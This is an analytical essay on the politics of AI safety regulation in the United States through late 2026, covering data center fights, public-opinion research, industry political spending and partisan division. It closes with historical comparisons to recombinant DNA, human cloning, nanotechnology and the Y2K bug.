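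Leicht calls the bill an "ineffective version of an ill-advised idea" and says that even people who might have supported it now defend it only as a way to send a message. He credits safety advocates with getting Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez interested in AI earlier, but thinks both would have turned against the industry anyway. He thinks the advocates should have prepared a better policy for them first. He concedes that someone who thinks disaster is very likely may reasonably accept any progress, however unreliable.

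### Would fewer data centers make frontier AI safer?

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, so a shortage of data centers could slow AI companies down. How much this would reduce the danger is uncertain, and direct evidence is hard to find.

Local limits probably do little more than move construction elsewhere. A developer that can't build in Piqua can apply in the next county, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centers in operation. A local ban also treats a data center that trains the most capable model in the world the same as one that handles office email. But if enough places refuse, delays and higher costs could slow the whole industry. New York and Texas both paused permits for large data centers in 2026, and pauses in a few more big states might slow it noticeably.

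A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, but it would not stop progress. A company's effective computing power for training depends on its hardware and on how efficiently it uses it:

effective computing power = hardware × efficiency

Suppose a company's hardware would normally double every year, and researchers also double its efficiency each year. The company's effective computing power then grows fourfold in a year. If the government freezes the hardware, effective computing power still doubles each year, so the company needs two years to reach the level it would have reached in one. These rates are illustrative, but any improvement in efficiency would weaken the freeze in the same way. The company could also move computers from serving paying customers to training.

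Such a delay could still be useful if governments and researchers used the time to work on safety. The bill might be most useful as a bargaining tool, because companies that wanted to build again would have a strong reason to support the laws that would end the halt. A shorter list of conditions would make that strategy more believable.

The companies' other obvious response would be to build abroad. To prevent this, the bill would ban exports of AI chips and related equipment to any country without comparable laws. That would stop them from building in many countries, but not in one that can make its own chips, such as China. It would also cut off exports to most American allies until they passed similar laws, including on subjects as far from AI safety as union labour.

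Companies may also be able to satisfy opponents of data centers without making their models any safer. ABC News reported that two days after the midterms, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked policymakers for clear rules on how the industry builds. If such promises lead to lower bills and less water use, many opponents will have got what they wanted.

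### Which warnings move people?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which dangers would move people to act. They want a public movement for AI regulation and suspected that warnings about extinction were a poor way to start one. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction.

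Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, like asking for someone's top two issues, forces people to choose.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about extinction did worst. According to the paper's summary, extinction was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

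Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own experience. The explanations are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that all three come from research on other subjects and have not been tested directly on AI.

The experiment ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show how many people an extinction warning would move if they saw it alone. It also measures what people say would move them, which may differ from what they do. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The experiment also used only three messages per theme, so a single message could shift a theme's average. One odd message about an AI therapist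 lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written extinction message could have done the same to the average for extinction.

The survey is also more than a year old and predates the alarm of September 2026. Quinnipiac has since found that 73% of Americans are concerned about a threat to human survival. But it did not ask people whether extinction or losing their jobs worried them more, so the ranking of the two might well be the same today.

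Trippenbach and colleagues advise advocates to begin with harms that people already recognise, then argue for rules that also apply to larger dangers. Their main example is the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Anger over these deaths could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and legal liability for developers. A government that had learned to audit chatbots for their effects on children would be better prepared to audit a model for whether it could help make a biological weapon. They compare this approach to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

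They do not expect this to happen by itself. A campaign might stop at age limits or parental controls, which could calm the public without giving any agency new skills, or it might provoke the industry into fighting back. The data center votes look like an early case of the first problem. Residents won almost everywhere, but zoning rules don't give anyone experience in evaluating AI models.

Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a mass movement devoted narrowly to AI safety is a bad idea, but they disagree with him about keeping safety issues quiet. They cite research suggesting that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public is not paying attention, and they think the technology industry would then get the policies it wants. Leicht replies in effect that the safety side is now well funded and has reasonable policymakers to talk to. Since September 2025, his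 view has done better in state capitals than in Washington.

### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Some researchers have the opposite worry, that dramatic warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in total, and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

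One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, or how serious they would be.

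The table compares the ratings of people who had read about extinction with those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, and a few would probably appear to succeed by chance, so the last column shows whether each result remained statistically significant after correcting for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | Yes |
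| The same | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | June | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| The same | June | +0.07 | No |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| The same | June | +0.11 | No |

Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, but did not consistently make them care less about present harms. The only real sign of distraction was the May result on seriousness, which did not appear again in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

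This is good evidence about individuals who have just read a few headlines, but weaker evidence about people who see such headlines for years, and it does not cover legislatures. A person can fairly easily worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee cannot use the same hearing time for both extinction and software used in hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

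*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the claim that talk of extinction has crowded out other subjects and found it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside that talk. Government action also gives the claim little support. For example, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, one of the few AI laws that Congress has passed, deals with a present harm.

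The Annenberg Public Policy Center found little sign of the reverse, in which attention to data centers and jobs crowds out concern about frontier models. While opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

### The public wants control, and specialists write the bills

The public also seems to care about the dangers experts fear most. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is close to researchers' worry about losing control of advanced systems, though some respondents may have been thinking of something more ordinary, such as an automated system that denies an insurance claim.

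The strongest federal proposals of late 2026 also concern frontier models, and two of them appeared within three months of Jacob Coxon's public warning about extinction. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft set out in some detail who would test a model and when. On Leicht's account, the extra attention should have made the proposals cruder. Sanders also moved closer to the main danger, from a bill about buildings in March to one about superintelligence in September.

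This is only weak evidence against Leicht. AI was in the news that autumn but wasn't a leading issue for voters, so lawmakers were still working under conditions closer to those he recommends. Neither proposal has been through the bargaining over a popular bill, when members add what their own voters want. Many members of the next Congress promised to do something about data centers, and such bargaining could easily put rules on electricity bills and rules on model testing into the same law.

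## Does attention mobilise opponents and divide the parties?

Once AI rules became a political issue, the companies they would affect began to organise. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the midterms. The donations have achieved little so far, and Congress has repeatedly failed to block state AI laws. Division between the parties may be a bigger problem. Democrats are now much more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious, although most voters in both parties still want safety to come before innovation.

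### Why business prefers quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way when voters are not watching. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in several countries, including France, Germany and Japan. Few voters follow takeover law, and the managers of large companies mostly got the rules they wanted. Managers knew far more about the subject than politicians or journalists, and no party expected to win votes by opposing them. Executive pay was different because it angers voters, which gives politicians a reason to overrule managers.

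The argument depends on what a legislator has to lose. If a senator sides with companies on an obscure technical rule, the companies may reward her with donations and useful advice, and few voters will find out. If the same vote leads the evening news, her next opponent can use it against her, and the companies' help may no longer be worth the political risk.

Salience is the key factor in this theory. Most Americans worry about AI but few vote on it, so the theory predicts that companies will win most fights over AI, especially over technical provisions inside large bills. It predicts that they will lose when one of those provisions becomes news, and will then try again where there is less public attention. The theory is less useful for explaining fights between companies. OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposite sides of the argument over AI rules, so a legislator who needs expert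 advice can choose between them.

### Ninety-nine to one

The first big federal attempt to block state AI laws began quietly. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's huge bill of tax and spending cuts. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, voted for the bill and said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. But Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the ban the top priority of technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and reported that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

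The Senate could pass the budget bill by a simple majority, but only if each provision was mainly about the budget. So Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban to deny additional federal broadband funding to states that kept regulating AI, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, a law firm's account. Cruz's first version covered $500 million in new money, but Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said that later wording applied the condition to the broadband programme's full $42 billion.

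By then the opposition was very broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Legislators from all 50 states also objected. The opponents had different reasons. Governors were defending their own powers, the AFL-CIO union federation was worried about workers, and parents whose children had died after online harms wanted to keep the right to hold companies accountable. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI copies of their voices.

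Cruz nearly split this coalition. He and Blackburn agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. More than 130 organisations opposed the compromise, and critics pointed out that even the exempt laws could lose their protection if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1 after four o'clock the next morning (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Cruz voted for it, and the only vote against came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider budget bill.

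The result was less certain than the margin suggests. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that only hours earlier the ban had seemed likely to survive. Once the compromise collapsed, the ban's supporters had nothing to gain by voting for an unpopular measure that was going to fail.

The episode fits Culpepper's theory fairly well. The ban passed the House while few people were paying attention and failed after it became publicly controversial. But the people who noticed it were mostly governors, attorneys general and organised groups, and there is little sign that ordinary voters followed a fight over broadband grants. Attention from people who can mount effective opposition may be enough to defeat a provision, as long as voters would probably side with them.

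### Each attempt has asked for less

The vote left nearly 100 state AI laws in force, with nearly 1,000 more bills pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that handles technology, promised to keep trying. That autumn, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws days later.

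The next serious attempt, the June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, offered twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in return for a three-year freeze on state laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Trahan is a Democrat.

The proposed period of preemption therefore fell from ten years to five, then three, and by December the main proposals in Congress included no preemption. The companies that wanted a single national rulebook had steadily lost ground. The midterms make a reversal less likely, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms even if Congress adopts a federal standard.

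Opponents of state AI laws did better outside Congress. The Justice Department filed a complaint against Colorado's AI law less than three weeks before the state replaced it with a much weaker one. Legislators had already wanted to change the law, but a court case over one state's rules attracts less attention than a Senate vote, and no politician has to defend it in an election campaign. If Culpepper's theory is right, companies and their allies will look for quieter settings like this. Privacy campaigners are still watching, however. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

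### Stopping a law and writing one

Public attention helped defeat the moratorium, but it has not produced a federal safety law. One reason is arithmetic. Suppose a bill has to get through a House committee, the full House, the Senate and the president, and has a 70% chance at each step. Its chance of becoming law is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%.

Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of four steps, so public attention can improve its odds at every step and still leave it more likely to fail than pass.

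People can also agree to reject something without agreeing on what should replace it. The Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress both opposed the moratorium, but they would probably write very different AI laws. Even a bill aimed at voters' most obvious grievance can fail. In 2026 Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. It did not pass, and Husted lost his seat.

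Public attention seems to help block laws more than it helps pass them, at least in Washington. The three state safety laws are a partial exception, but companies helped negotiate them, and California's and New York's were milder than the original bills, roughly as we would expect from quiet politics.

Either side can also benefit from the advantage of opposing a proposal. In 2025 it helped people who wanted AI rules, because the Senate was considering a proposal that would have removed those rules. It will help the industry when the proposal is a licensing system, as it did in 2024, when companies lobbied Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047.

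### What the companies' money bought

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. It is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. The timing suggests a response to the defeat in that vote, but its founders also had the cryptocurrency industry's example to copy. That industry spent about $40 million on the 2024 Ohio Senate race, in which its critic Sherrod Brown lost his seat, and other politicians noticed.

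A rival network, Public First, followed within months. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describe the two sides:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
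| Main known donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Money received | $125 million | $40 million from Anthropic, to the network's nonprofit |
| Money passed to its super PACs | $40 million to its two main party arms | About $24 million from the nonprofit |
| New York primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

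*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated its gifts should not pay for election spending. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the nonprofit does not have to publish its donors or its spending. On the other side, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke the disclosure rules.

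The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of it went on one candidate, Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Stan's figures add up to slightly more. Bores lost in June even though his side spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not keep a supporter of AI safety from winning. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, an attempt to frighten legislators away from AI rules gave the subject more publicity.

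Leading the Future then became much more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The advertisements were also cautious. Koltai examined more than 300 online ad campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. One arm of Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another arm called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised Trump to some voters and criticised him to others. Campaigns often talk about whatever wins votes, so this does not prove that the donors were hiding their interest in AI, but an industry confident of public support would presumably have mentioned AI.

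In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, Molly White (2026), who tracks technology companies' election spending, put total spending by AI groups at $79 million across 68 seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. Her *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) listed the twelve competitive races whose results were known the morning after the election. AI groups had spent money on nine of them at some stage, helping eight Republicans and two Democrats. Seven of the Republicans lost, and both Democrats won.

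The biggest loss was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. She lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In October, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

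### A bad year to be a Republican

Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 as AI "boosters", based on their votes and public statements. Most of the Republicans who kept their seats may also have been boosters, and if so, the figure is little evidence that voters punished candidates for supporting the AI industry.

Republicans were going to do badly regardless of their views on AI. Five weeks before the election, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed Democrats ahead by 51% to 39%. Republicans backed by Public First were also vulnerable. The group had spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win his primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election in a district redrawn to favour his party. In Kansas, Democrats won a Senate seat where AI groups had spent only $81,000. A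 swing that size could also explain the South Carolina result, even if data centers had no effect.

A fairer test would check whether Republicans who supported the industry lost more ground than Republicans who did not support it, in districts that had voted similarly before. None of these tallies does that. Democratic campaigns and their allies also spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, so voters did hear the argument many times. The election shows that AI money could not save candidates in a bad year for their party, but it is unknown how many votes, if any, they lost because of that money.

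Politicians may draw the stronger conclusion anyway. A super PAC gets much of its power from legislators' fear of being its next target, and after November they have less reason to fear this one.

### Which party owns the worry?

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but Democrats have caught up. In Pew's 2021 survey, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, the shares were 50% and 51%.

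The partisan gap may now be reversing, with Democrats more worried than Republicans. In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov and Pew asked different questions, so their results can't be read as a single trend, but a 24-point gap between the parties is large. The poll came days after Trump called fears of extinction a hoax. Some Republicans were probably taking his side, though the poll can't show whether they held different views a month earlier.

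The parties are much closer on policy. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritised safety over innovation. The parties split over Trump's handling of AI policy. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved, while Republicans approved by 40% to 18%, with 42% unsure. Many Republican voters therefore had no settled view of their president's position and could still move towards or away from it.

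Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September found that 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle it and 40% trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, noted that AI was the only issue in the poll where Republicans led at all. Republicans trailed on AI by 32 points among voters under 30 but led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64.

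Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll had Democrats ahead on AI by 42% to 29%. Democrats led by almost exactly the same margin in the race for the House, so perhaps many people were naming the party they preferred, and the lead did not reflect a rapid shift on AI. Another 29% said there was no difference or gave no opinion, more than on any of the other six issues. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) also found many people unsure or trusting neither party in early October, with only a small Democratic advantage.

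### Is AI becoming the next climate change?

American voters in both parties once held fairly similar views on climate change, then moved far apart as their leaders did. The same could happen with AI, and there are already some signs of it. Trump has used the word "hoax" for the dangers of both climate change and AI. Democrats spent the autumn attacking data centers, while Trump told towns that refused them they would end up "backwards and poor". Members of Congress have also split on data centers. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), Republicans averaged 3.64 on the subject and Democrats 1.97.

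But the same scorecard found the parties close together on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. Republican voters also differ from Trump on data centers. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that Republicans opposed a data center in their community by 52% to 18%, and even Trump's strongest supporters opposed one by 42% to 25%.

The AI industry is also more divided than the fossil fuel industry was over climate policy. Oil and coal companies mostly wanted the same thing and gave most of their money to one party. AI companies are openly funding both sides of the argument, and the network on each side has a Republican arm and a Democratic arm. Many prominent Republicans also have their own reasons for wanting rules. Josh Hawley dislikes large technology companies, and Blackburn wants to protect musicians. Governor Sarah Huckabee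 Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led Republican governors in opposing the moratorium.

For now, AI looks like two separate political issues. Data centers are well on the way to becoming a partisan issue among politicians, though not among voters. The safety of frontier models is not yet a partisan issue, and the gap YouGov found is the main reason to worry that it will become one.

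This matters most for Congress. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Any federal safety law before 2029 will therefore need Republican votes, and probably his signature. Celeste Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three main proposals in early December. If Republican voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, she may gain few Republican allies in Congress.

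## What happened with other technologies that became famous early?

Climate change made headlines years before Americans divided over it by party. Genetic engineering, human cloning, nanotechnology and the Year 2000 computer problem also became famous before they had done the harm people feared. Early attention seems to have helped most with genetic engineering and the Year 2000 problem, where experts could test how serious the danger was and most of the people who had to act had their own reasons to do so. It helped least with climate change, where the remedy threatened some of the world's largest industries.

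### Biologists stop their own experiments

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer and urged Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the plan and he put the work on hold.

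By 1973 biologists had a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), every laboratory observed the request, although nobody could enforce it.

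The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. It had 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained who might have to pay if an experiment hurt someone. His talk frightened the scientists into agreeing on recommendations the next day, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for MIRI of the episode's possible lessons for people worried about AI. The scientists voted by show of hands to resume most of the research, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

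The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines and issued them on 23 June 1976. A scientist who ignored them could lose funding. Companies didn't have to follow them, but most did.

### Seventy-five hours of testimony

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been talking about Frankenstein. Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 to pause the riskier experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), an article by activists who wanted a much broader halt. The council later extended the pause by three months.

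Cambridge also set up a review board of nine residents, none of them research scientists. The city manager had considered and rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, according to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council made almost all of the board's recommendations law. Vellucci proposed a complete ban, and after it was defeated he voted for the ordinance.

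Unlike the NIH guidelines, the Cambridge rules also bound private laboratories. Phillip Sharp, who co-founded the drug company Biogen, said in GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that settled rules "took away a lot of uncertainty" and made the city a perfect place for the company. David Clem, a councillor at the time who later developed buildings for biotechnology firms, agreed. Both men profited from the biotechnology boom, and the firms also had Harvard and MIT nearby, so the rules were probably only part of the attraction. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who testified about the dangers, still thinks the rules should have been stronger, and points out that they didn't stop his colleagues from becoming millionaires.

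### How the DNA rules loosened

Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against them. Two major bills got through committee, but none reached the floor, according to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

Fredrickson, the NIH's director, admitted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed rewriting within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. But the first version had no procedure for changing it. Hearings, lawsuits and an environmental review followed, and the revision took effect only in January 1979.

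The new version of the recombinant DNA guidelines let the NIH amend them after publishing a proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting. The NIH relaxed containment twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted work with the standard strain, which about 80% of studies used. It rejected a proposal to make the guidelines entirely voluntary. Fredrickson had insisted on guidelines partly because he could revise them more easily than a law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

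Twenty years after the Asilomar conference, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most of the work was unregulated. They had helped organise it, so they were hardly neutral, but they did complain that government agencies still treated genetically engineered plants more strictly than plants from ordinary breeding, even though the latter could contain unknown genetic changes.

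The voluntary system also had weaknesses. Yi describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results after discovering the breach and only later destroyed them. Herbert Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech, turned to artificial genes partly because the guidelines did not cover them.

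Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop, think and then relax rules as they learn. But Grace concludes that the dangers discussed there were close to non-existent, so it is much weaker evidence that the scientists' rules would have prevented an epidemic if the danger had been real.

### Dolly and the baby nobody made

In February 1997 news leaked that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Many people feared that somebody would soon clone a human. Attention peaked that year and revived in the early 2000s, when several groups announced that they would try to clone a human.

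UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, adopted a declaration against reproductive cloning, the cloning of babies, within nine months. The Council of Europe agreed on a ban in 1998, and Britain passed a law in 2001 with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A human rights issue*. In the United States, members of both parties introduced bills, but Congress enacted none (The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*).

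Countries failed to agree on a global treaty against cloning babies, even though hardly any government defended the practice. France and Germany asked the UN for a treaty in August 2001, but some countries also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, and others refused. After almost four years, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, as UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) recounts. The working group recommended trying again with a ban on reproductive cloning alone, which might well have succeeded the first time.

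Counts of national bans on human cloning vary. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* put the number at fewer than 30 of 191 countries, while the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* put it at about 46. The number depends partly on what counts as a ban. China, for example, had no cloning law but prohibited reproductive cloning through ministerial regulations, according to *Variations and voids*, a survey of thirty countries.

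Some of these laws needed correcting. Australia banned both kinds of cloning in 2002, then changed its law in 2006 to license research on cloned embryos, while keeping a 15-year sentence for implanting one. The Australian state of Victoria had passed its own ban in 1984, which was so vaguely worded that it caused problems for gene therapy research, according to Relias Media's *Twinning/cloning laws are more regulated elsewhere*. Victoria's law is the clearest premature rule among these cases, but it was written thirteen years before Dolly became famous.

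By 2020, scientists had been able to clone human embryos for nearly seven years, but Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, knew of nobody who had tried to make a cloned baby. Laws can't be the whole reason, because many countries never banned it, as Greely also noted. Cloning was also very unreliable. Dolly was born after 276 failed attempts, according to Vice's *Twenty Years After Dolly the Sheep, We’re No Closer to Cloning Humans*, and failures on that scale with human mothers would have been horrifying. The bans probably strengthened an existing taboo, at little cost, since few people had a financial stake in cloned babies.

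### Grey goo

Nanotechnology means building things on a scale of billionths of a metre. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could copy themselves. If each one took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, a single machine would go through 36 doublings in ten hours:

2^36 ≈ 69 billion machines.

"Grey goo" was his name for what might happen if such machines escaped and consumed every living thing.

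Fear of nanotechnology peaked between 2000 and 2004. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that scientists should give up some lines of research. In 2002, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a swarm of tiny machines that kills people. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium, and British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried.

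The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In their 2004 report, they found no sign that self-copying machines were on the way. They were more concerned about the tiny particles that companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen, because some might be toxic when inhaled. Drexler himself wrote that year that nanotechnology did not require self-copying machines.

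Governments passed no laws on grey goo. The main American statute, passed in 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion for research. Rules on particles came slowly, and the EU, for instance, only made cosmetics companies label nanomaterials from 2013. Twenty years after the scare, nobody had built anything like Drexler's machines, and most people had forgotten the subject or had never heard of it. In a 2006 poll, about seven in ten Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. The scare seems to have done some good, because it led to an expert review that found a more realistic problem.

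### The bug that programmers fixed

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 would subtract 35 from 99 and correctly get 64. In 2000, it would subtract 35 from 00 and get −35. People feared that such errors would stop pension payments, ground aircraft and cut off electricity on 1 January 2000.

Programmers had known about the Y2K bug since at least the 1970s, but the public took notice only in the late 1990s, and attention peaked in 1999. Governments mostly relied on coordination and publicity. President Clinton appointed a council to push agencies and industries to fix the bug, and Congress passed a law in 1998 that protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about it. The US Commerce Department estimated that fixing the bug would cost the country about $100 billion between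 1995 and 2001. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

Then very little happened. An American spy satellite system malfunctioned for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Within weeks people were calling the whole thing a hoax, and twenty years later many still remembered it as one.

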